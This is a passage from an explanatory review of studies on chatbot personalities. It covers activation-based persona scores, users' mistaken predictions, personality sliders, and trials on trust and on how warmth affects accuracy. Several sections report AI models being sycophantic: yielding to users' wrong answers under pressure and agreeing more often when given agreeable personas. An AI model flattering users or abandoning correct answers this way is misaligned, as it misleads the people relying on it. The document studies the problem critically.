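4. They averaged Llama's activations for each group of replies and subtracted the cold average from the empathetic one. The result is the persona vector for empathy.

The persona score measures how far a new system prompt moves the model in that direction:

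score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a is the list of the model's activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt, when it has processed the whole text. The persona vector is b, and ‖b‖ is its length. The dot product a · b is the total you get by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the empathy vector is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If a user's prompt produces the activations (2, 1), its score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A colder prompt that produces (−1, −0.5) scores (−3 − 2) / 5 = −1.

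These raw scores are hard to interpret on their own, and their range differs between traits. Karny and colleagues therefore had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait as strongly as possible, and divided users' scores by the highest score those prompts produced. If the highest was 4, a raw score of 2 becomes 0.5, and the tool shows the chatbot as 0.5 "empathetic" and 0 "unempathetic". They scaled negative scores the same way, using the lowest score.

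To test the scores, the researchers asked Haiku for system prompts at five levels of each trait and checked how closely the scores followed the levels. The fit was good for five of the eight vectors, moderate for sycophancy and encouragement, and poor for hallucination (making things up). This is evidence that the scores reflect the intended trait, at least when Haiku writes the prompt, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the chatbot's replies. Short prompts also scored more strongly than long ones with the same meaning.

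### What 80 people predicted

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a companion that gives emotional support in difficult times. Each person then predicted how the chatbot would behave on eight scales from 0 to 10. On the sycophancy scale, for example, 0 meant a sycophantic chatbot and 10 an honest one. The researchers split each answer into two predictions, one for each end of the scale, which produced 16 traits. They left out "toxic" because no prompt had activated it.

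The predictions differed significantly from the persona scores for 11 of the remaining 15 traits. The table gives the errors as effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the average error by how much the errors varied from person to person. Positive values are overestimates, negative values are underestimates, and asterisks mark significant errors. The last column shows how well the scores followed the levels in Haiku's test prompts, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

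| Scale | Error at one end | Error at the other end | Fit of the score (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funniness | Funny 1.04* | Serious −1.82* | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Encouragement | Encouraging 1.19* | Discouraging −0.17 | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Formality | Casual 1.06* | Formal −0.35* | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | Honest 1.06* | Sycophantic −0.42* | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | Truthful 0.98* | Hallucinatory 0.18 | 0.34 |
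| Empathy | Empathetic 0.74* | Unempathetic 0.01 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Toxicity | Respectful −0.29* | Toxic (left out) | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sociality | Social 0.03 | Antisocial 0.23* | 0.73 to 0.90 |

The figure for "respectful" is recalculated from the test statistic, because the paper's printed value of −0.17 doesn't match it.

Karny and colleagues see a strong optimism bias in these results, because people expected more of the desirable traits and less of the undesirable ones than the scores showed. Empathy, honesty and sycophancy fit this pattern, but people underestimated "respectful" and overestimated "antisocial". The largest error was for "serious", which the researchers class as neutral.

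### Whether the predictions were really wrong

The count of 11 errors overstates how varied the results are, because each person answered only eight questions. Someone who expects an honest chatbot and gets one that scores as sycophantic has made one mistake, but it can count as both an overestimate of "honest" and an underestimate of "sycophantic". The same goes for funny and serious, and for casual and formal. But each of the eight scales has a significant error at one or both ends.

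A more serious problem is that the predictions and the scores use different units. Suppose someone writes a warm prompt and answers 9 out of 10 for empathy, which converts to 0.8. If the persona score is 0.5, as in the example above, the person has overestimated empathy by 0.3. But the 0.5 came from dividing the chatbot's raw score of 2 by 4, the score of the most empathetic prompt Haiku could write. If Haiku's best prompt had scored only 2.5, the same chatbot would score 0.8 and the prediction would be exactly right. People who answer 9 probably mean "very empathetic" and don't know what Haiku's most extreme prompt looks like.

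Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may have made predictions look more extreme than people meant. That could explain the overestimates, but not why people underestimated "serious" and "formal". Those underestimates could arise if the two scales have different neutral points. An answer of 5 means neither funny nor serious, while a persona score of 0 means only that the activations don't point either way along the vector. The researchers describe no step to make a neutral prompt score 0. If most prompts score as somewhat serious regardless of their content, people will seem to underestimate seriousness. A companion for difficult times may also actually be more serious than its creators expected.

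People did much better by correlation, which doesn't depend on where a scale starts or how wide its range is. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected an especially empathetic chatbot had usually written a prompt with a high empathy score. They had a reasonable idea of how their chatbot would compare with other people's, even if they misjudged the level of a trait.

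The scores also reflect only the system prompt, not the conversation. A user who describes a bereavement will probably get more sympathy than one who asks for a packing list. In a later study, the same researchers simulated conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model. Messages written to draw out empathy raised its empathy score by an average of 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who predicted a very empathetic companion may have been imagining this kind of conversation. If so, their predictions could have been closer to the chatbot's behaviour than the scores were.

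Neither the chatbots' creators nor anyone else rated the chatbots' replies, so the study can't show that the chatbots were less honest or more sycophantic than people expected. Llama 3.2 3B was also poorly suited to testing this, because the researchers found its conversation too inconsistent for reliable analysis when they considered it for their later study.

The creators gave average scores of about 6 out of 7 when asked whether they had arrived at the character they wanted. These ratings don't prove that their predictions were accurate, since a sycophantic companion can be very pleasant to talk to. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chart gave both low priority, and then reported receiving false information from the chatbot, which was consistent with the chart.

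The warning about sycophancy is plausible for other reasons. Karny and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm also made them less reliable. Someone who writes "be supportive" may not think about what the chatbot will do when the user is wrong. To test this, researchers would need to compare predictions with behaviour. They could ask each creator to predict how strangers will rate the chatbot after talking with it, then have ten strangers rate it on the same scale. Any difference would be an error in the creator's prediction, measured without converting between units.

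### What seeing the scores changed

After making their predictions, 42 of the 80 participants saw their chatbot's persona scores in a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt.

People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their prompt as people who didn't see it (an average of 1.64, compared with 1.58), and the two groups' final prompts had similar persona scores. The chart also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Nobody predicted the traits again after seeing it, so its effect on the accuracy of their predictions is unknown.

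The people who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7). The evidence is thin for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust. The difference was barely significant (p = .042), and it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the groups' survey answers. The group with the chart had also started out slightly more trusting, though not significantly so, and trust didn't rise reliably more in one group than in the other.

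If the effect is real, it isn't obviously good. The chart typically showed less honesty and more sycophancy than people had predicted, which gave them a reason to trust the chatbot less. Karny and colleagues suggest that people may have found it reassuring to see how the system worked.

### A chart that follows the conversation

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, addressed several of these problems in a study of 246 people. They used the larger Llama model and new vectors for six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The scores followed the levels in test prompts much more closely than before, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people also rated 60 of these prompts, which another Claude model had written, on a ten-point scale. Their ratings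 were on average within about one point of the level each prompt was meant to have.

This time, participants read a system prompt instead of writing one. The prompt was for either a helpful assistant or a bold role-playing character. Participants predicted the chatbot's six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Everyone first did this without a chart. In a second session with the other prompt, some again had no chart, some saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and some saw a chart that changed after every message and highlighted the trait that had shifted most.

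Both charts brought people's ratings closer to the model's scores, by about 0.36 standard deviations, and made them less overconfident about predicting the model. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one, by a further 0.32. This is a more useful result than higher trust, but the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores the charts displayed, so participants could do well by remembering the chart. Karny and colleagues treat the comparison for predictions made before the chat mainly as a check that people understood the charts. Whether the charts help people predict what a chatbot will write remains untested.

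The changing chart addresses a real problem. A user's messages can alter a chatbot's traits, and its personality can drift over many turns, so even a perfect prediction from the system prompt would go out of date. Users may do better to correct the personality as they go.

### Adjusting a personality during the conversation

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues let their 60 participants configure a GPT-4.1 chatbot in conversations about a deadline, a nightmare and a team. The chatbot had eight sliders, one for each of Kovačević and colleagues' dimensions. Each slider had five positions, and the system prompt described the behaviour for each one. At the lowest decency setting, for instance, the chatbot could mock and insult the user, and at the highest it was "extremely gracious".

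Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation. Each conversation had six turns, and participants could move one slider after each turn. The table shows which settings changed most between the start and end of a conversation, and the most common way of adjusting them.

| Conversation | Changed most | Changed least | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Neuroticism, instability, subservience | Engagement, serviceability | Exploring and fine-tuning (63%) |
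| Nightmare | Instability, serviceability | Decency, vibrancy | Moving settings up and down in response to the chatbot (63%) |
| Team | Subservience, neuroticism, profoundness | Instability | Making few changes (48%) |

The pattern for the deadline conversation is uncertain, because Jayasiriwardene and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that most people in it settled on the chatbot's traits early.

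People seldom changed how decent or engaged the chatbot was, which suggests that they knew what they wanted from those sliders and roughly got it. They moved the sliders for neuroticism, subservience and instability the most. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues interpret these changes as corrections, made when a trait disrupted the conversation. If so, people hadn't foreseen what an anxious or moody chatbot would be like to talk to. But the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have moved the sliders out of curiosity.

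Many participants saw their changes reflected in the replies. One said that raising decency turned a "borderline rude" chatbot into a respectful one, and another said that more vibrancy made it warmer. But 15 of the 60 reported that the sliders had little effect, which is a high number given that the system prompt instructed the model to make the differences obvious and "not subtle".

Parts of the prompt may have worked against the sliders. Its general rules required the chatbot to guide the user with questions and to save its complete answer for the sixth and last exchange. A user who turned engagement down to 1 was asking for short, detached replies, but the rule about questions still applied, and some participants complained that lowering engagement changed nothing. At the highest serviceability setting, the chatbot was supposed to solve problems "quickly and completely", but it could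 hardly do that while holding back the solution. One participant found the wait for the answer annoying.

Some neighbouring positions were also nearly the same. At level 2 for neuroticism the chatbot showed "slight hesitation", and at level 3 it occasionally hedged. One participant said that a notch or two wasn't always noticeable. Participants who did notice a change may have seen what they expected, because they knew which slider they had just moved. Secretly disconnecting one slider for some participants would show how often people report a change that hasn't happened.

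Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 personalities, and one participant found it hard to imagine what all the settings would produce together. Seven asked for ready-made personalities, such as a business coach, that they could adjust. ChatGPT already offers adjustable presets, but a preset's name and description can still mislead users, as with its Professional preset. If the travel company lets customers choose their assistant's personality, it could show how each version would answer the question they have just typed, so that they can compare replies instead of predicting them from labels.

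## How personality settings affect trust and satisfaction

Companies give chatbots personalities hoping that customers will enjoy using them and trust them. In trip planning, people preferred a moderate personality to a weak one, though it is less clear that they prefer it to a strong one. The style people trust most seems to depend on the task. A chatbot that keeps to a correct answer when users disagree can get worse ratings than one that gives in.

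### The trip-planning trial

In the *Vibe Check* trial, 150 American adults each had ten minutes to plan a summer day in New York with one of three versions of a GPT-4o assistant. Rahman and Desai had created the low, medium and high versions with their Trait Modulation Keys. The prompt for the low version described it as unkind, careless and anxious, as well as quiet and conventional. The high version was the opposite on every trait.

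Participants then rated the assistant on six qualities. The table gives averages, except for likeability, where the figures are medians.

| Rating | Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Likeability | 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| Human-likeness | 1 to 5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment | 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it | 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
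| Trust | 1 to 7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The medium assistant scored significantly higher than the low one on all six measures. It scored significantly higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability, although the paper's abstract describes it as outperforming both on every measure. Its averages on the other four measures were also higher than the high assistant's, and the difference in intention to use was close to significant (p = .056), so a larger trial might have found more differences.

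The high assistant didn't score significantly better than the low one on any measure, which is surprising because its prompt asked for the kindest, calmest and best-organised version of the three. Participants' comments may explain this. Some called the low assistant flat, but one found the high assistant "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader. Rahman and Desai conclude that the strong personality made people doubt the assistant's sincerity and competence.

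The cheerleader complaint is about energy, so high extraversion may have been the main problem. If so, an assistant that was very kind and very organised but only moderately lively might have done better than the medium one. The trial can't test this because it changed all five traits together.

Task completion also doesn't explain why people preferred the medium assistant. Of its 50 users, 41 finished all seven planning steps in time, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one.

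Rahman and Desai argue that commercial chatbots are too expressive, since models without a personality prompt describe themselves as very agreeable and open. But the trial did not include an unprompted assistant, and a model can score high on a questionnaire without sounding overly enthusiastic. A travel company deciding whether to write a personality prompt would need to compare the medium version of the assistant with an unprompted one.

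### Whether users perceived the settings

The trial doesn't show which traits people perceived, because none of its questionnaires had users rate the assistant's Big Five traits. The only check on the settings was the model's own answers to questionnaires.

The likeability scale comes closest to measuring perceived agreeableness, because its five items include "kind" and "friendly". The medium assistant scored higher on it than the high assistant, whose prompt asked for more agreeableness. Users may not have found the high assistant any kinder, or its enthusiasm may have irritated them so much that they rated it lower on every item.

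The missing ratings matter most for the trial's other question, which was whether people prefer an assistant that resembles them. Participants had filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire before the chat, and Rahman and Desai compared their scores with the assistant's settings:

similarity = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) / √80

The assistant is assigned a score of 1 on every trait in the low version, 3 in the medium version and 5 in the high version. Two scores can differ by at most 4, so the five squared differences add up to at most 80, and similarity runs from 0 to 1.

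For example, a customer might score 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, 3 for extraversion and 3.5 for emotional stability. The squared differences from the high assistant's scores are then 1, 1, 1, 4 and 2.25, which add up to 9.25. The customer's similarity to the high assistant is 1 − √9.25 / √80, or 0.66. The similarity to the low assistant is 0.32.

These figures are based on the intended traits, but the customer reacts to the traits they perceive. Zou and colleagues had users rate chatbots in a travel-planning task, and we can use the average ratings to estimate what this customer might perceive.

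| Assistant | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Similarity to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, as intended | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Low, as intended | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| High, as perceived | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.10 | 3.27 | 4.50 | 0.80 |
| Low, as perceived | 3.27 | 3.20 | 2.93 | 1.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |

The high assistant is about twice as similar to the customer as the low one when similarity is calculated from the intended traits. When it is calculated from the perceived traits, the difference in similarity between the two assistants shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11. Agreeableness accounts for 6.25 of the 7.79 points of squared difference that remain between the customer and the low assistant. On the other four traits, the customer would see the low assistant as fairly similar to themselves.

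This is only an illustration. Zou and colleagues set one trait at a time, so none of their users talked to a chatbot that was low or high on all five, and the trial's prompts were longer and more specific. But it shows how much a similarity score can change when it is calculated from users' impressions instead of the intended traits. The medium assistant scores 0.80 for this customer on its intended traits, the same as the high assistant does on its perceived ones, so it isn't certain which version the customer would find most like themselves. Asking users fifteen more questionnaire items after the chat would have settled this.

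### How much similarity added

Similarity correlated with all six ratings in the trial, from 0.23 for human-likeness to 0.30 for likeability. However, similarity depended heavily on which assistant a person had used. Its median was about 0.72 for the medium version, 0.54 for the high one and 0.30 for the low one, because most people's own scores were closer to 3 than to 1 or 5. Similarity would therefore have correlated with the ratings even if people liked the medium assistant simply because it was pleasant to use.

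Rahman and Desai therefore controlled for the version. Similarity then explained only another 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in each rating. The increase was significant only for trust, and that result is borderline, with a p-value of .049 for the added variation and .084 for the coefficient.

The researchers also sorted participants into three groups by how well they matched their assistant, and the best-matched group gave the highest ratings. But 77% of that group had used the medium assistant, while the other two groups were almost entirely people who had used the high or the low one. Comparing the groups is therefore mostly the same as comparing the three assistants.

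Their advice to focus on matching extraversion and emotional stability has the same problem, because it is based on single-trait correlations that don't control for the version.

### Different styles for different tasks

The best personality for a chatbot may depend on the task. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) had 26 people use three assistants built on GPT-4.1. One was prompted to have an extraverted style, another a conscientious style, and the third a neutral style. Each person did three tasks, one with each assistant: planning six days in Turkey on £1,000, choosing a smartphone for £600 to £800, and checking claims about a three-day detox diet. The assistants had neutral names that didn't reveal their personalities.

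The table shows how much people trusted each assistant and were willing to rely on it.

| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip to Turkey | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Smartphone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

Users trusted a different assistant most in each task, and the effect of the assistant on trust varied significantly with the task (p = .037). Their overall ratings followed the same pattern, but the variation across tasks just missed significance (p = .051).

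The comments help explain this. People planning the trip liked follow-up questions that led to the next decision, while people buying a phone complained that the questions delayed a recommendation. One phone buyer wanted "more technical dialogue" and less emotion. For the diet task, several people wanted evidence and links to research.

The study spread 26 people over nine combinations, so each average comes from only eight or nine ratings. Most participants were young men, many of them in computing. The study is good evidence that a style can suit one task and not another, but weaker evidence for these pairings of style and task.

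Abukar and colleagues also did not ask users about each assistant's personality after the task, to avoid revealing what they were studying. They checked the prompts with a questionnaire and compared the conversations. The extraverted assistant averaged 146 words per reply, the neutral one 115 and the conscientious one 90. Trip planners may have trusted the extraverted assistant because its longer replies gave them more information, whether or not they found it outgoing.

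The extraverted assistant's success is consistent with the high assistant's poor results in New York, because the high assistant was extreme on all five traits, while the extraverted one was set only on extraversion and otherwise kept the model's defaults.

### Whether a chatbot should match its user

Psychologists call the tendency to like people who resemble us similarity-attraction. A 1995 experiment by Nass and colleagues suggested that it extends to computers, and *Vibe Check* summarises several later studies that give this some support. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged, and more willing to buy, when a service chatbot's extraversion matched their own. Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a chatbot that was about as dominant as they were.

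Abukar and colleagues provide a little evidence that people trust an assistant more when its personality resembles their own. The more a participant's extraversion outweighed their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the extraverted assistant over the conscientious one (p = .019). The effect on overall ratings was not significant. Comparing two assistants is a better test than correlating similarity with ratings, because an assistant that everybody liked would not produce this pattern.

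Other studies found that matching the user's personality does not always help. According to the same review, Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented theirs rather than resembled it. In 2025, Spagnolli and colleagues matched a health assistant to its users' Big Five profiles and found no significant advantage. When Amin Kuhail and colleagues tested three traits separately in an advice chatbot, matching helped mainly for extraversion and made no strong difference for agreeableness or conscientiousness.

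Much of the evidence for matching a chatbot's personality to the user's concerns extraversion or dominance. People plausibly differ in how much of these traits they want, since a talkative assistant suits some customers and tires others. Few people want a rude assistant, even if they are rude themselves. Völkel and Kaya found that most users tended to dislike disagreeable chatbots whatever their own agreeableness, though very agreeable users were especially fond of agreeable ones. For a trait like agreeableness, raising the level for everyone makes more sense than matching it to each user.

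Matching also depends on users perceiving the trait. Users in Zou and colleagues' study could barely detect openness, so a company that matched customers on that trait might be adjusting something they would barely notice. The chatbots' questionnaire scores also poorly predicted what the study's users enjoyed.

The travel company's possible gain hardly justifies making customers take a personality test before they can book a hotel. The company could instead let them choose the assistant's style. Participants in Abukar and colleagues' study strongly favoured this option, and liked the idea of automatic adaptation almost as much. This shows that people want a choice, but not that they would choose well.

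### Training a model to be warm

A company may want a warm assistant, one that seems friendly and well disposed towards the customer. Warmth overlaps with agreeableness, the trait users perceive most readily, but it may make the assistant less accurate.

The main evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

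On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, well below the increase of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The increase was larger when the user's message gave the model a reason to be gentle. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. Agreeing with such an answer is a form of sycophancy. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

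The damage barely showed in scores on general knowledge and maths tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A company that ran only those standard tests would probably miss the problem.

Fine-tuning can harm a model whatever the tone of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that warmth caused the harm.

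Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They enlarged the set of conversations to 15,870 and trained three models, including one from the *Nature* study, separately on the original replies and on warm versions of them. Training on the original replies did at least as much harm as training on the warm ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, general conversations and short factual tests. When they used training examples closer to the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies.

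Their results still suggest that warmth can do some harm. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm training with closer examples lowered all three models' scores, by 9 to 23 points. All three scored higher when the training used a warm tone only for emotional support, and one even improved on its score from before training. Fine-tuning can clearly do harm by itself, but a uniformly warm tone seems to add to it, at least when a model is pressed to say something it doesn't believe.

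### Asking for warmth in the prompt

The travel company would be writing a prompt rather than training a model. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this approach by putting their warmth instructions into the system prompts of three of the original models. Accuracy fell less than it did after training, and less predictably, since some models and tasks showed no drop. The largest drops came when users stated a wrong belief, up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

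Shi and colleagues compared eight prompts on two models, and the same instructions could help one and hurt the other.

| Model and test | Plain prompt | Warm prompt from the *Nature* study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 73% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical reasoning | 43% | 22% |

The researchers suspect that the long warm prompt happened to help Llama reason through the maths problems. On GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that asked for warm replies to emotional messages and direct replies to factual ones avoided nearly all the loss in maths and gave the best trivia score. A travel assistant could follow the same rule by sympathising over a cancelled flight and then plainly stating the rebooking deadline.

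No prompt reduced sycophancy much. In a test designed to provoke it, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%, even with the best prompt.

Giving a chatbot an agreeable persona can also make it more sycophantic. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and sent each persona 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, they agreed less often.

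But in those same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B's average sycophancy score was 0.36 by default and 0.05 with a persona. An agreeable persona may therefore be riskier than a blunt one but no worse than the default. The messages were also mostly about ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas giving way on a practical question, such as whether a 40-minute connection is long enough, would be.

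### When users prefer the less reliable chatbot

Satisfaction ratings may not reveal any of this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared three system prompts they wrote for GPT-5.4-mini with the model's default. The "objective" prompt told the model to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. The other two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. Naveed and Fain first tested whether the model kept to its answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

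| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The objective version was the most accurate under pressure, and users liked it least. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also scored lowest on satisfaction and below the default on trust (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with users so often.

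This doesn't show that people want wrong answers, because the accuracy test was separate from the policy discussions and most participants couldn't have known which version would stick to correct answers under pressure. The objective prompt also changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it disagreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which of the two people disliked. In a separate study of 198 people who got feedback on emails they had written, the final emails were about equally good with every version. Still, a company that chose among the four personality prompts by customer ratings alone would have rejected the most reliable one.

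Telling a model to put accuracy first may not solve the problem either. *FIGS* (2026) tested such a prompt on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but in seven it significantly increased failures of "calibrated validation", or giving users the acknowledgement their situation deserves. A prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of the four models tested.

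An experiment could separate the effects of tone and agreement by varying them independently. Suppose customers wrongly insist to a travel company's assistant that 40 minutes is enough to change planes. The assistant could correct one group bluntly and another kindly, and agree bluntly with a third and kindly with a fourth. If customers trusted the assistant nearly as much after a kind correction as after kind agreement, the company could ask for warmth in the prompt and focus on making sure the assistant doesn't back down.
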